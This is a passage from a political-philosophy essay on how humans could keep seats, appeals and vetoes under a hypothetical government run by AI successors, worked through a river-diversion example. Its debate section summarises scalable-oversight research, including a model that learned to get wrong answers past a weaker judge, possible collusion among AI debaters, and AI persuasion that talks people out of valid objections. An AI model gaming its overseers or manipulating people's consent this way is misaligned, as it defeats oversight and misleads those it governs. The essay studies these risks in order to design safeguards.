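Seats could also make things worse. Once humans sit on the council, it can describe the diversion as a decision humans took part in, even though they all voted against it. The human members might also come to value their access and soften their objections to keep it. If a region's representatives attended every meeting for thirty years and changed nothing, the region might have done better to stay off the council and protest loudly.

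### New Zealand's Māori electorates

New Zealand's Māori electorates, which date from 1867, are one of the longest-running examples of reserved seats for an indigenous people. Parliament created four seats, at first as a temporary measure, when the Māori share of the population would have justified at least three times as many. The number stayed at four for well over a century. Since 1996, when New Zealand held its first election under proportional representation, the number has depended on how many Māori enrol in these electorates. It has been seven since 2002, in a parliament of about 120. Voters of Māori descent can choose the Māori roll or the general roll, but candidates for the Māori seats do not have to be Māori.

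People disagree about how much New Zealand's Māori seats have achieved. In 1986 a Royal Commission on the electoral system recommended abolishing them if the country adopted proportional representation. It worried, among other things, that politicians in the other electorates had little reason to court voters on a separate roll. Many Māori wanted to keep the seats, which they had come to see as an expression of their standing under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, and Parliament kept them.

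In 2004 New Zealand's Labour government passed a law that vested most of the foreshore and seabed in the Crown and stopped Māori from pursuing ownership claims through the courts. Labour had won all seven Māori seats at the previous election, but it passed the law despite objections from its own Māori members. One of them, Tariana Turia, left and co-founded the Māori Party, which won four of the seven seats in 2005 and five in 2008. The National Party, which lacked a majority of its own after the 2008 election, then made a support agreement with the Māori Party. In 2011 Parliament replaced the law, though many Māori thought the replacement inadequate.

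The Māori seats gave their holders little power over a government that had the votes it needed and rather more over one that was looking for partners, roughly as the Banzhaf example suggests. The effect of the seats is hard to isolate because Māori also vote for party lists, win general electorates, protest and go to court. The people on the river might have no such alternatives, and the AI blocs might not need partners.

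A simple majority in New Zealand's Parliament could abolish the Māori seats, whereas changing the voting age takes three-quarters of the members or a referendum. To be more secure, human seats in a society run by AIs would need to be written into a constitution that neither humans nor AIs could amend alone.

### Who would sit?

Pettit distinguishes two kinds of representative. A responsive representative acts on the instructions or known wishes of the people she represents, so someone representing farmers would change her vote if they changed their minds. An indicative representative resembles the people she represents, so what she thinks is evidence of what they would think. A panel of farmers chosen by lot would be indicative. Farmers would control a responsive representative through their instructions, and an indicative panel through the way they chose it.

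Human members of either kind would struggle to keep up with a council that settled forty technical questions in a morning. The obvious remedy is an AI advocate that sits on the council and speaks for humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an artificial person trained on a vast body of human writing could plausibly reason about the human standpoint better than humans could reason about the artificial person's. Such an advocate might explain the farmers' position more clearly than the farmers could.

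An AI advocate could be a responsive representative, consulting every household in the region each evening and tracking every amendment to the plan. But the farmers' instructions would leave gaps. If they told it to protect the river, for example, they might not have said whether to accept the loss of a tenth of the flow in exchange for a reservoir. The advocate would decide hundreds of such questions by its own judgement. If the farmers could not correct or dismiss it, it would be a second power outside their control. They would also need to recognise when it was serving them badly, which is difficult when it understands the issues much better than they do.

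An advocate copied from the same system as the council's planners would be a poor choice, because it might find their arguments convincing for the same reasons they did. The humans would still formally hold ten votes, but an AI bloc would control them.

The advocate does worse as an indicative representative. It has no crops and will never be thirsty, so its satisfaction with a plan is not evidence that a farmer would be satisfied. Engineers could train it to predict farmers' verdicts and check its predictions against panels of real farmers. Its opinions would then be some evidence of what farmers think, but only while the panels kept meeting, because people's views change as they argue.

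A whole-brain emulation, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain, might avoid this problem by thinking like a human while keeping up with the council. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine one called Emma, which a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They argue that making such a system serve human goals, through methods such as confinement, surveillance and changing its goals, could easily wrong it if its interests matter morally. The farmers might get a loyal advocate only by becoming its masters, which would be awkward for republicans to recommend. If they left it free to form its own views, it might end up agreeing with the council.

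The safest arrangement is probably for humans, some elected and others chosen by lot, to hold the seats and cast the votes, with AI advocates as their staff. The staff could read documents thousands of pages long and draft questions for the members to ask. They would still influence what the members noticed, but members could vote against advice they disliked.

### Would extra weight for humans be fair?

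AI successors could reasonably object to guaranteed seats for humans if they were persons too. Suppose a million humans hold 10 seats and 900 million AI citizens hold 90. Each human then has a hundred times as much representation as each AI citizen. Majority rule is attractive partly because it ignores who cast which vote, and this arrangement gives that up. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy.

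Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a basis for the objection. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person is someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could still be a person and the political equal of any human. They do not think present systems have these capacities, and they expect that future ones would acquire them only through deliberate design.

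But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar deny that equal standing requires identical treatment. Existing principles of justice suit beings who are mortal, embodied and roughly equal in ability. Artificial persons could split into duplicates, merge, restore themselves from a saved copy and live indefinitely, so their claims on society would differ from human ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two groups under something like the law between peoples. If humans and AI successors did form two peoples, ten human seats would seem more like the equal Senate representation of Australian states with unequal populations than a hundredfold bonus for each human.

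This argument permits different treatment without showing that the difference should favour humans. AI successors could accept every step and still conclude that slow, poorly informed persons need guardians more than seats. Humans would still have to justify the extra weight.

Several familiar arguments for guaranteeing humans seats work badly in a society run by AI systems. Shulman and Bostrom note that some contractarian theories, which base justice on terms the parties would agree to, might give humans a large share if humans held great power over digital minds, but in this society the AI systems hold the power. People might also claim a right to favour members of their own community, but AI systems that had worked for years as administrators and assistants would belong to that community too. Shulman and Bostrom also compare privileges for humans to the protection societies give minorities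 with expensive needs, such as the elderly and disabled. This comparison is more promising, but it supports looking after humans, which doesn't obviously require giving them seats.

The republican reason seems better. The AI successors operate the sluices, which gives them a power over humans that humans could not control with an equal vote. Guaranteed seats would offset this slightly. The argument does not depend on humans mattering more, and it would also support seats for AI persons in a society where humans operated the sluices. The concession would be small, since ten human votes would seldom decide anything, even on a divided council.

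Humans may have a practical interest in a principle of legal recognition that applies to both humans and AI. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could grant legal personality to AI, that none must, and that all should refrain for now. But he adds that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise humans. The state grants legal recognition, so if AI successors ran the state, they would decide whether humans received it. Humans who had insisted that only humans could count would then be badly placed to ask for guaranteed seats.

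An argument from exposure also justifies giving human votes extra weight only on matters where humans are exposed. Farmers have a strong claim to extra weight on water and land, but hardly any on how AI successors store their backups. Hobbs discusses a similar proposal by Diana Meyers, who would limit majority rule on issues integral to people's identities and let it decide more peripheral ones. He objects that people often disagree about which issues are integral. The council and the farmers could have a similar dispute about the diversion. The council might classify it as a technical question about cooling, which would leave the ten human votes with no extra weight.

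## Could humans appeal against decisions they cannot follow?

If the council classed the diversion as a technical question and outvoted its ten human members, the farmers' next step would be to appeal. An appeal depends on several things, and the farmers would need all of them.

### The parts of an appeal

Somebody must have the right to bring an appeal, which lawyers call standing. A farmer whose channel runs dry is an easy case. But the diversion might take a fiftieth of the water from each of four thousand households, too little to make an appeal worth the trouble for any of them. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) is about AI companies rather than AI rulers, but its conditions for effective public challenge apply here too: the ability to organise, separation of powers, and independent sources of information. On the river, the ability to organise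 would include letting a farmers' association appeal on behalf of all four thousand households.

The appeal also needs grounds. The farmers could argue that the council never consulted them, or that it broke a promise, without understanding any of the plan. They would have to understand one part of the plan to argue that its forecast for August is wrong, and nearly all of it to argue that the diversion does more harm than good, which is probably the complaint they care about most.

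Even a mixed tribunal that both sides trusted to hear appeals might rely on the AI successors for its records and forecasts. If it had to use the council's planning system to check whether the council's plan was sound, the farmers would in effect be appealing to the council. To be independent of the council, the tribunal would need its own budget and hydrologists.

An appeal can also be decided too late. If the council opens the sluices in April and the tribunal hears the case in September, the farmers can win after the crop has died. Human courts sometimes suspend a decision while they consider it, usually when the harm would be hard to undo. This is harder with a very fast government, because during a three-month suspension the council might take thousands of other decisions that assume the plants will get their water, and each of them would make a ruling for the farmers more disruptive.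 But if every appeal suspended the decision automatically, anyone could delay any decision for three months by filing one.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the tribunal can't tell who is right. People who challenge an official decision usually have to show what is wrong with it. Under that rule, the farmers would lose every case that was too hard for the tribunal to follow.

Finally, a successful appeal needs a remedy. The tribunal might cancel or change the plan, order compensation, or send the decision back to the council. Judges who don't want to take over policy often send decisions back, and officials sometimes then reach the same decision with better reasons, which AI successors would presumably be very good at finding.

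### Rights against automated decisions today

People in the European Union already have some rights to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or contractual necessity. When either of those two exceptions applies, the person can still request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

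The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights fairly generously. In 2023 it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held that a company can't satisfy a person's related right to information by handing over a complicated formula.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member governments appear to have dropped the change in a draft compromise, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft was not final, but Article 22 was still in force unchanged at the time.

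The second right, in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, is newer and narrower. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. People significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using the system if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation might help someone prepare an appeal, but Article 86 does not provide a right to appeal.

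Article 86 also excludes the high-risk systems under point 2 of the Act's list, which covers critical infrastructure, including safety components in the supply of water. A farmer could not use this right to find out why an automated system had closed a sluice for safety reasons, and a system that only shared out the water might not be on the list.

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The right to an explanation arguably applies already, because Article 86 is in a section on remedies, outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But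 the right may be of little use until the rules for the systems themselves apply.

Both rights depend on humans having power over whoever uses the machine. Human intervention helps a rejected borrower because a bank employee can overrule the software, and the bank complies with the courts because the state can fine it. In an AI-run society, the farmers might get a sympathetic human official who has no authority over the council. Human intervention also assumes that the human reviewer can understand the case roughly as well as the machine did.

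### Rost's argument

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have nearly always relied on an unstated assumption of cognitive comparability, meaning a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those they govern. Rawls wants rulers to justify the use of power with reasons that citizens can assess. Pettit wants citizens to contest arbitrary power, so they must be able to recognise it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks for less, since he considers an authority legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, whether or not they follow its reasoning. But they must still be able to check its record.

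To test it, he sets six requirements for any AI system with a governing role:

- legitimacy;
- accountability;
- corrigibility, which means that people can correct the system or shut it down;
- non-domination;
- subsidiarity, which means that the system takes only the decisions that lower levels can't handle;
- resilience, so that the system's failure would not bring everything else down with it.

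Rost applies these six requirements to an imagined superintelligence with far less power than the council on the river. It has a limited constitutional mandate that humans must renew periodically, and they can suspend or dissolve the system. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He still finds that it fails four of the six requirements for structural reasons. Better institutions, such as several AI systems checking one another, might deal with the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. He thinks political theory itself would have to change to deal with the other two, legitimacy and non-domination.

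The argument depends on a distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people can't see it, either because they lack the tools or because somebody is hiding it. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, with warnings, although the developer kept its workings secret. The underlying model was simple enough for people to understand if the developer had disclosed it. For complicated AI systems, research into their inner workings might eventually reveal their reasoning, as disclosure would have done for COMPAS.

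Even if the council disclosed every step of its calculation, the farmers might still be unable to follow it. The disclosure would satisfy the letter of Pettit's transparency condition but give them no basis for arguing against the decision. Rost expects incomprehensible reasoning to be normal under a superintelligent ruler. He argues that a ruler that used only reasoning humans could follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having.

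He then argues that several safeguards would fail together. A central bank may keep its deliberations secret, but legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target, and appoint somebody else, so a strong check can make up for a weak one. If a ruler is incomprehensible, citizens can't assess its reasons, so it lacks legitimacy. Overseers can't evaluate its performance, so it isn't accountable. The people it governs can't tell what to contest, so it dominates them. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all depend on people being able to judge what the ruler is doing. The people on the river might be given forecasts, written answers to their members' questions and a right of appeal, but be unable to use any of them for the same reason.

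### How far does the argument reach?

An obvious objection is that Rost assumes his result. He defines the system as far beyond human understanding and then measures it against standards that require human understanding, so it could hardly pass.

Rost replies that his framework gives varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while sentencing software partly fails the one for legitimacy. This is a weak reply because humans run or supervise all of those institutions. A test could distinguish finely between them and still automatically fail every superhuman ruler. His better reply is to admit that the standards carry democratic commitments and to propose asking, for each failure, whether the ruler or the theory is at fault. On that reading, he has found a hidden premise in theories of government, which seems right and useful,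 but he hasn't shown that no acceptable arrangement is possible.

People also probably don't need to follow the reasoning behind a decision in order to check it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check in a minute that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, the council might find a cooling scheme by a search that no human could follow, and then show the farmers in a page or two that the scheme leaves the river full. Rost's claim that a comprehensible ruler would lose its advantage seems to overlook that an AI could reason in one way and justify the result in another. Many decisions have no short check, though, and a plan that trades this decade's harvests against the region's prosperity in sixty years is probably one of them.

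Could the farmers ignore the reasoning altogether and judge the council by its results, as patients judge surgeons? Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government, and he has three doubts about it:

1. The ruler's own actions change the world, so nobody can easily say what would have happened otherwise.
2. The ruler can foresee how people will measure its performance, and can influence those measures.
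3. It may be the only one able to tell whether the measures capture what people care about.

The first doubt is serious in the river case. Suppose farm incomes fall after the diversion, and the council says they would have fallen further without it. The farmers have no second valley for comparison, but they can still see whether the water reaches a painted mark on the bridge in August. Results are much easier to judge against a fixed standard than against what might have happened. But the farmers would see the result only after the council had caused it, which is late for an appeal about this year's crop.

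Rost's word "capability" also covers both understanding and power, and a group can have one without the other. A council no cleverer than the farmers would still dominate them if it controlled the sluices and they didn't. The domination comes from that control, though reasoning the farmers can't follow makes it harder to contest. Tools that let them follow every step of the plan would improve their appeals, but the council would still control the sluices.

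Some philosophers think government by experts would be wrong even if its results were excellent. According to Stone's summary of his paper, Sean Donahue accepts that the common objections to expert rule may not apply to AI, but objects that AI rule would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally as a group. If he is right, even a council that never made a mistake would deprive the farmers of that chance. A tribunal could hardly remedy this, since an appeal has to identify something wrong with a particular decision.

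### Can weaker judges decide between stronger advocates?

Humans may be able to decide cases they could not have worked out themselves. AI safety researchers have been testing this for a different purpose, to help humans or weaker AI models supervise stronger ones. In a method called debate, two AI advocates argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, right or wrong. Farmers who had only the council's account of its plan would be in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

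*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, and could question the AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and covered obscure developments in science and technology. It analysed 507 human judgments across several set-ups, with each participant reading only one debate or consulting only one adviser.

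| Correct human judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before a lone adviser | After a lone adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Hearing both sides helped participants in each experiment, but hearing only one side did not. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, however, and the large gain in the second experiment started from a low base, partly because about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

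A tribunal that is right around 60 per cent of the time would be useful mainly to people who already have some idea where the mistakes are. Suppose the council adopts a hundred plans, ten of them flawed, and the farmers appeal against them all. The tribunal would strike down six of the flawed plans and 36 of the 90 sound ones, and the council could fairly complain that appeals did more harm than good. If the farmers appealed against only twenty plans, including all ten flawed ones, the tribunal would strike down six flawed plans and four sound ones.

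Panels might do better than single judges. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the human judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further. A human tribunal might therefore do well to vote before its members talk, whereas juries talk first.

The style of argument can also move verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rhetorical devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The effect might be smaller with ordinary arguments, because the researchers kept only debates in which the devices had swayed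 at least one AI judge. They also could not establish an effect for any single device.

The judges on a tribunal could also be weaker AI systems that humans trusted, though the evidence for this is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that when they gave AI judges no particular prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but most of the other judges showed no significant gain and one small model got much worse. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than judges in a mistaken one. The reverse was true in more varied panels. Deliberation among identical AI judges might therefore make a tribunal less likely to reach the right answer.

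*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge assess answers to programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

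Debate may also keep an AI system from learning to fool its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer when training included an opposing critic. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the judge favoured length, and the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time.

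These gaps in ability are all small next to the one in the river case. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap grows. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, and modelled a chain of overseers in which each system, once checked, helps to check a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, at which the stronger chess player would be expected to win about ten games in eleven, oversight through debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time, and it succeeded less often against still stronger systems. That figure comes from a model fitted to present systems, so it is a rough guide at best. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, which would be a real worry if AI successors argued both sides of the farmers' appeal.

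### Talking an objection away

Much of what happens around an appeal lacks the opposing argument that a weaker judge hears in the debate experiments. For example, a farmer who is thinking of objecting to a plan might first ask the council's helpful AI spokesman about it, and decide not to object without hearing the case against it.

Something like this happened in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. In 140 sessions, a participant began with the right answer and a lone AI adviser then argued for the wrong one. The participant still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3 per cent of those sessions. People gave up correct answers far less often when the adviser faced an opponent.

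AI is also more persuasive than the humans who might argue against it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who started out opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, the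 AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did.

The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. People mostly could not tell when a persuader gave them false information.

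The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers about politics, and farmers defending their own water might be harder to persuade. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about people's opinions but less so about appeals, which have deadlines. A farmer whom the council talks out of appealing in March might oppose the diversion again by November, after the deadline has passed.

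Persuasion threatens appeals because outsiders cannot tell whether the council has answered a farmer's objection or just talked her out of it. In both cases she withdraws and says she is satisfied. Pettit's virtual control depends on people staying silent because they have no objection, and a persuasive enough council could produce that silence even if its plan was bad. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed people's minds while 95.7 per cent of its claims passed the researchers' threshold for accuracy. The council could likewise win over the farmers without lying, by telling them many true things about cooling plants while saying very little about August.

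In the same research, disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not had that effect. So the council's spokesman should have to tell the farmers, who would already know it was an AI, that it is trying to win their agreement.

### What would help?

The simplest change would be to reverse the burden of proof. The council would have to show that its plan was sound, and would lose the appeal if it failed. It would then have a reason to look for plans with short checks, or to find a short check for a plan it already had. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier work that trained AI systems to write solutions that a weaker checker could verify, so AI systems may be able to learn this skill.

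But a very persuasive council could meet the burden too easily, so the tribunal would need to ask whether it had itself checked the justification, not just whether it felt convinced. Reversing the burden would also deprive the farmers of some good plans that have no justification humans can check. A reasonable compromise would be to reverse the burden only for decisions that could do the farmers serious and lasting harm.

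Independent AI advocates could help the farmers find mistakes and explain them to the tribunal. The evidence supports using an advocate more capable than the judges, built separately from the council's planners, to write one good critique of the plan. The tribunal would then have to check the critique's claims. It should also cap the length of both sides' arguments, since greater length gave an unfair advantage in work by Kenton and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues admit that a cap can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point properly, and the flaw in the diversion might be subtle. As with AI delegates on the council, the harder problem is how the farmers could know that the advocate was on their side.

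Simple rules would require the least human understanding. Suppose the region's constitution forbids the council from letting the river fall below the mark on the bridge between June and September. Any farmer can see a breach without reading the plan, and the tribunal can confirm it by sending somebody to look. There is no forecast to dispute and little for a persuasive spokesman to argue about. A rule like this also avoids most of Rost's doubts about judging by results, because nobody has to say what would have happened otherwise.

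Simple rules are crude, however. In a severe drought the river might fall below the mark whatever the council did, and an exception for droughts would make the rule depend on forecasts and experts again. The council might also keep the river exactly at the mark but pump the groundwater from under the farms. The farmers could ask for a second rule about wells, but they would have to think of it first, and the council would find gaps much more easily than they could close them. This suggests keeping such rules for essentials, such as drinking water and a minimum summer flow, and leaving the rest to advocates and a reversed burden of proof.

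## What would a human veto protect, and at what cost?

The farmers win an appeal only if a tribunal agrees with them, even when the council bears the burden of proof. With a veto, they could refuse the diversion without anyone's agreement, and without understanding the forecast or finding a flaw in the plan. That is a great advantage for people dealing with a council much cleverer than they are, but it would also let them refuse for bad reasons or for no reason.

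### Kinds of veto

An absolute veto ends a proposal, whereas a suspensive veto only delays it. Either kind may cover everything a government does or only certain subjects, such as water and land.

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) describes Belgium's "alarm bell", a suspensive veto. The lower house of parliament has a Dutch-speaking and a French-speaking group, and either can use the veto if it thinks a bill would damage its vital interests. Work on the bill then stops for 30 days while the government looks for a solution. The two groups have equal numbers in the government, which decides by unanimity, so the solution has to suit both. If the government finds none, it will almost certainly have to resign. The groups have rarely used the procedure.

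The delay works because Belgian ministers could lose their jobs when it ends. If the council had nothing to lose, a 30-day delay would give the farmers little more than a month's notice.

It also matters who holds the veto. Suppose each of the region's four thousand households could veto any plan, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a given plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody would object is less than 2 per cent, so almost nothing would ever pass. A veto held by the households as a group, perhaps used by majority vote, avoids this problem but takes time to organise. Swiss citizens have a similar power, since they can force a referendum on a new law by collecting enough signatures. *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring* (Levy and O'Flynn, 2024) gives this as an example of a veto located outside government and parliament.

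The region could also leave the veto to its representatives, such as the ten human members of the council. They could read the plans and act quickly, but they would be easier to persuade or bribe than four thousand households.

### Three vetoes and their fates

The best-known veto in republican history belonged to the tribunes of Rome. According to tradition, the plebeians (the common citizens) walked out of the city in 494 BC and came back only when the patricians let them have officers of their own. There were later ten tribunes, and any one could block a magistrate's act or a bill. Pettit counts this as editorial control. The consuls, who headed the government, took the initiative, but they had to persuade the tribunes not to use the veto.

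Tribunes commanded no soldiers. They relied on the plebeians' oath to treat anyone who harmed a tribune as an outlaw whom any citizen could kill. The oath, and the number of people who might act on it, made ignoring a tribune dangerous.

The arrangement lasted for centuries, but a tribune could also veto his colleagues, so rich senators needed only one friendly tribune out of ten to block a popular measure. In 133 BC a tribune named Marcus Octavius vetoed a bill by his colleague Tiberius Gracchus to distribute public land to poor citizens. In response, Gracchus had the popular assembly vote Octavius out of office. Later that year a crowd of senators and their followers beat Gracchus to death, although the oath should have protected him. A century later, Augustus, the first emperor, took the tribunes' powers without taking the office.

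The *liberum veto* of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth let a single deputy in the Sejm, its parliament, stop a bill by objecting to it. Because the Sejm treated the laws of a session as one package, his objection could also end the session and cancel everything it had passed. The nobles defended the rule as an expression of their equality, since no majority could bind them without their agreement.

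Historians usually date the first use of the liberum veto in the Polish-Lithuanian Sejm to 1652. By the eighteenth century, neighbouring powers were paying deputies to use it to break up sessions, and only one Sejm completed its business in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them. The Commonwealth had other weaknesses, including a small army, so the veto was not the only cause of its collapse. But Russia and Prussia had worked to preserve the veto, which suggests they thought it useful.

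The people on the river could have the same trouble if each human member of the council held a veto. An AI bloc that wanted to stop a rival bloc's plan would only need to persuade one human out of ten. Given how persuasive AI systems already are, it would probably succeed, and the humans would be blamed for the deadlock.

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president of the United States, developed a general theory of the veto. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he contrasted the numerical majority, a majority of individuals, with the concurrent majority, which requires the consent of each major interest in society. He thought the danger of paralysis would make the interests compromise, much as jurors who must be unanimous usually reach a verdict. He cited the Roman tribunes and even the Polish Sejm as examples, and pointed out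 that the Polish system had lasted for two centuries.

South Carolina had already tried a version of this in 1832, when a state convention declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. Congress authorised the president to use force, but it also lowered the tariffs, and the state backed down.

Calhoun most wanted to protect slaveholding, which he called "a positive good". His theory gave slaveholders a veto over a national majority that might one day turn against slavery. It gave nothing to enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population. A minority can therefore use a veto to keep its power over people who are even weaker. If a few large landowners spoke for the people on the river, they might veto a plan to supply poorer human villages and call the veto a defence of humanity.

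### Many checks, but no veto for each citizen

Pettit wants every citizen to be able to contest what the government does, but he doesn't give each of them a veto. For him, contesting a decision means making an argument that an impartial forum can reject, and a citizen with a veto could block the decision without going to the forum.

Pettit's example of a prison in somebody's backyard shows the problem with giving every citizen a veto. The residents near each possible site could refuse, so the state could never build one. Everyone who wanted the prison would also depend on the goodwill of each person who could block it, and republicans fundamentally object to that kind of dependence.

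In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit (2024) nevertheless defends a state in which many bodies can check one another. He calls such a system "polycentric" and traces it to the Greek historian Polybius, who admired how the consuls, senate and people of Rome could each oppose the others. The modern version includes courts, two chambers of parliament, a central bank, an electoral commission and ombudsmen. Unlike a citizen with a personal veto, these bodies work under rules, and other bodies and the public can challenge them.

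Thomas Hobbes warned that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and critics of the United States make a similar complaint about gridlock. Pettit concedes much of this complaint. The House of Representatives, the Senate and the president can each obstruct the others, and legislators may break with their own party on any vote. A lobby therefore needs to win over only a few legislators, and sometimes just one, to stop a bill.

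Pettit replies that gridlock comes from dispersing power radically, and that moderate dispersal avoids it. In Australia, the members of parliament who choose the prime minister risk bringing the government down if they stop supporting it, so they tend to stick together. A party can therefore promise a programme at an election and carry most of it out. The governing party may still not control the Senate, but Pettit says the two chambers settle most standoffs by negotiation, because the ruling party badly wants a compromise.

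Pettit calls parts of this explanation tentative and says it needs empirical checking. Any two countries differ in many ways besides how they choose the head of government. Australia has also had at least one serious deadlock, in 1975, when the Senate held up the budget and the governor-general dismissed the prime minister. But it seems right in general that the number of vetoes matters less than whether the people who hold them have reason to settle.

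On the river, that would depend on who suffered during a standoff. If the plants needed the water by June, the council would have a reason to bargain. If the council could wait for years while the farmers needed its approval to repair their flood banks, the pressure would fall on the farmers despite their veto.

### Ten votes and a veto

A single veto held jointly by the human members would be a moderate addition to the council described earlier, in which three AI blocs have 40, 35 and 15 votes and humans have 10. Suppose a proposal needs both 51 votes and human consent. Without the veto, humans were decisive in only one of the eight possible line-ups of the AI blocs. With it, they are decisive in four, because they can stop every proposal that would have enough votes with their support.

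| | Decisive without a human veto | Decisive with a human veto |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (10 votes) | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Bloc of 40 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Bloc of 35 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Bloc of 15 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

A veto matters even more when the AI blocs agree. Seats alone are then worthless, but with a veto humans decide whether each proposal the blocs unanimously support passes.

The veto doesn't help the humans pass their own proposals, however. If they propose the hill reservoir, they still need 41 AI votes.

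### The council makes an offer

A veto is worth less than it looks if the other side writes the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explained why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They considered officials, such as a school superintendent, who want the largest possible budget and propose a figure that local voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, which might be last year's budget or nothing. The official, whom Romer and Rosenthal call the agenda setter, therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority would still prefer to the fallback.

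The same reasoning applies to the river. The council wants to divert its entire flow, while the humans want to divert two tenths, perhaps because that would be enough to prevent the spring floods. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The humans vote as one and have an absolute veto, but only the council can make proposals.

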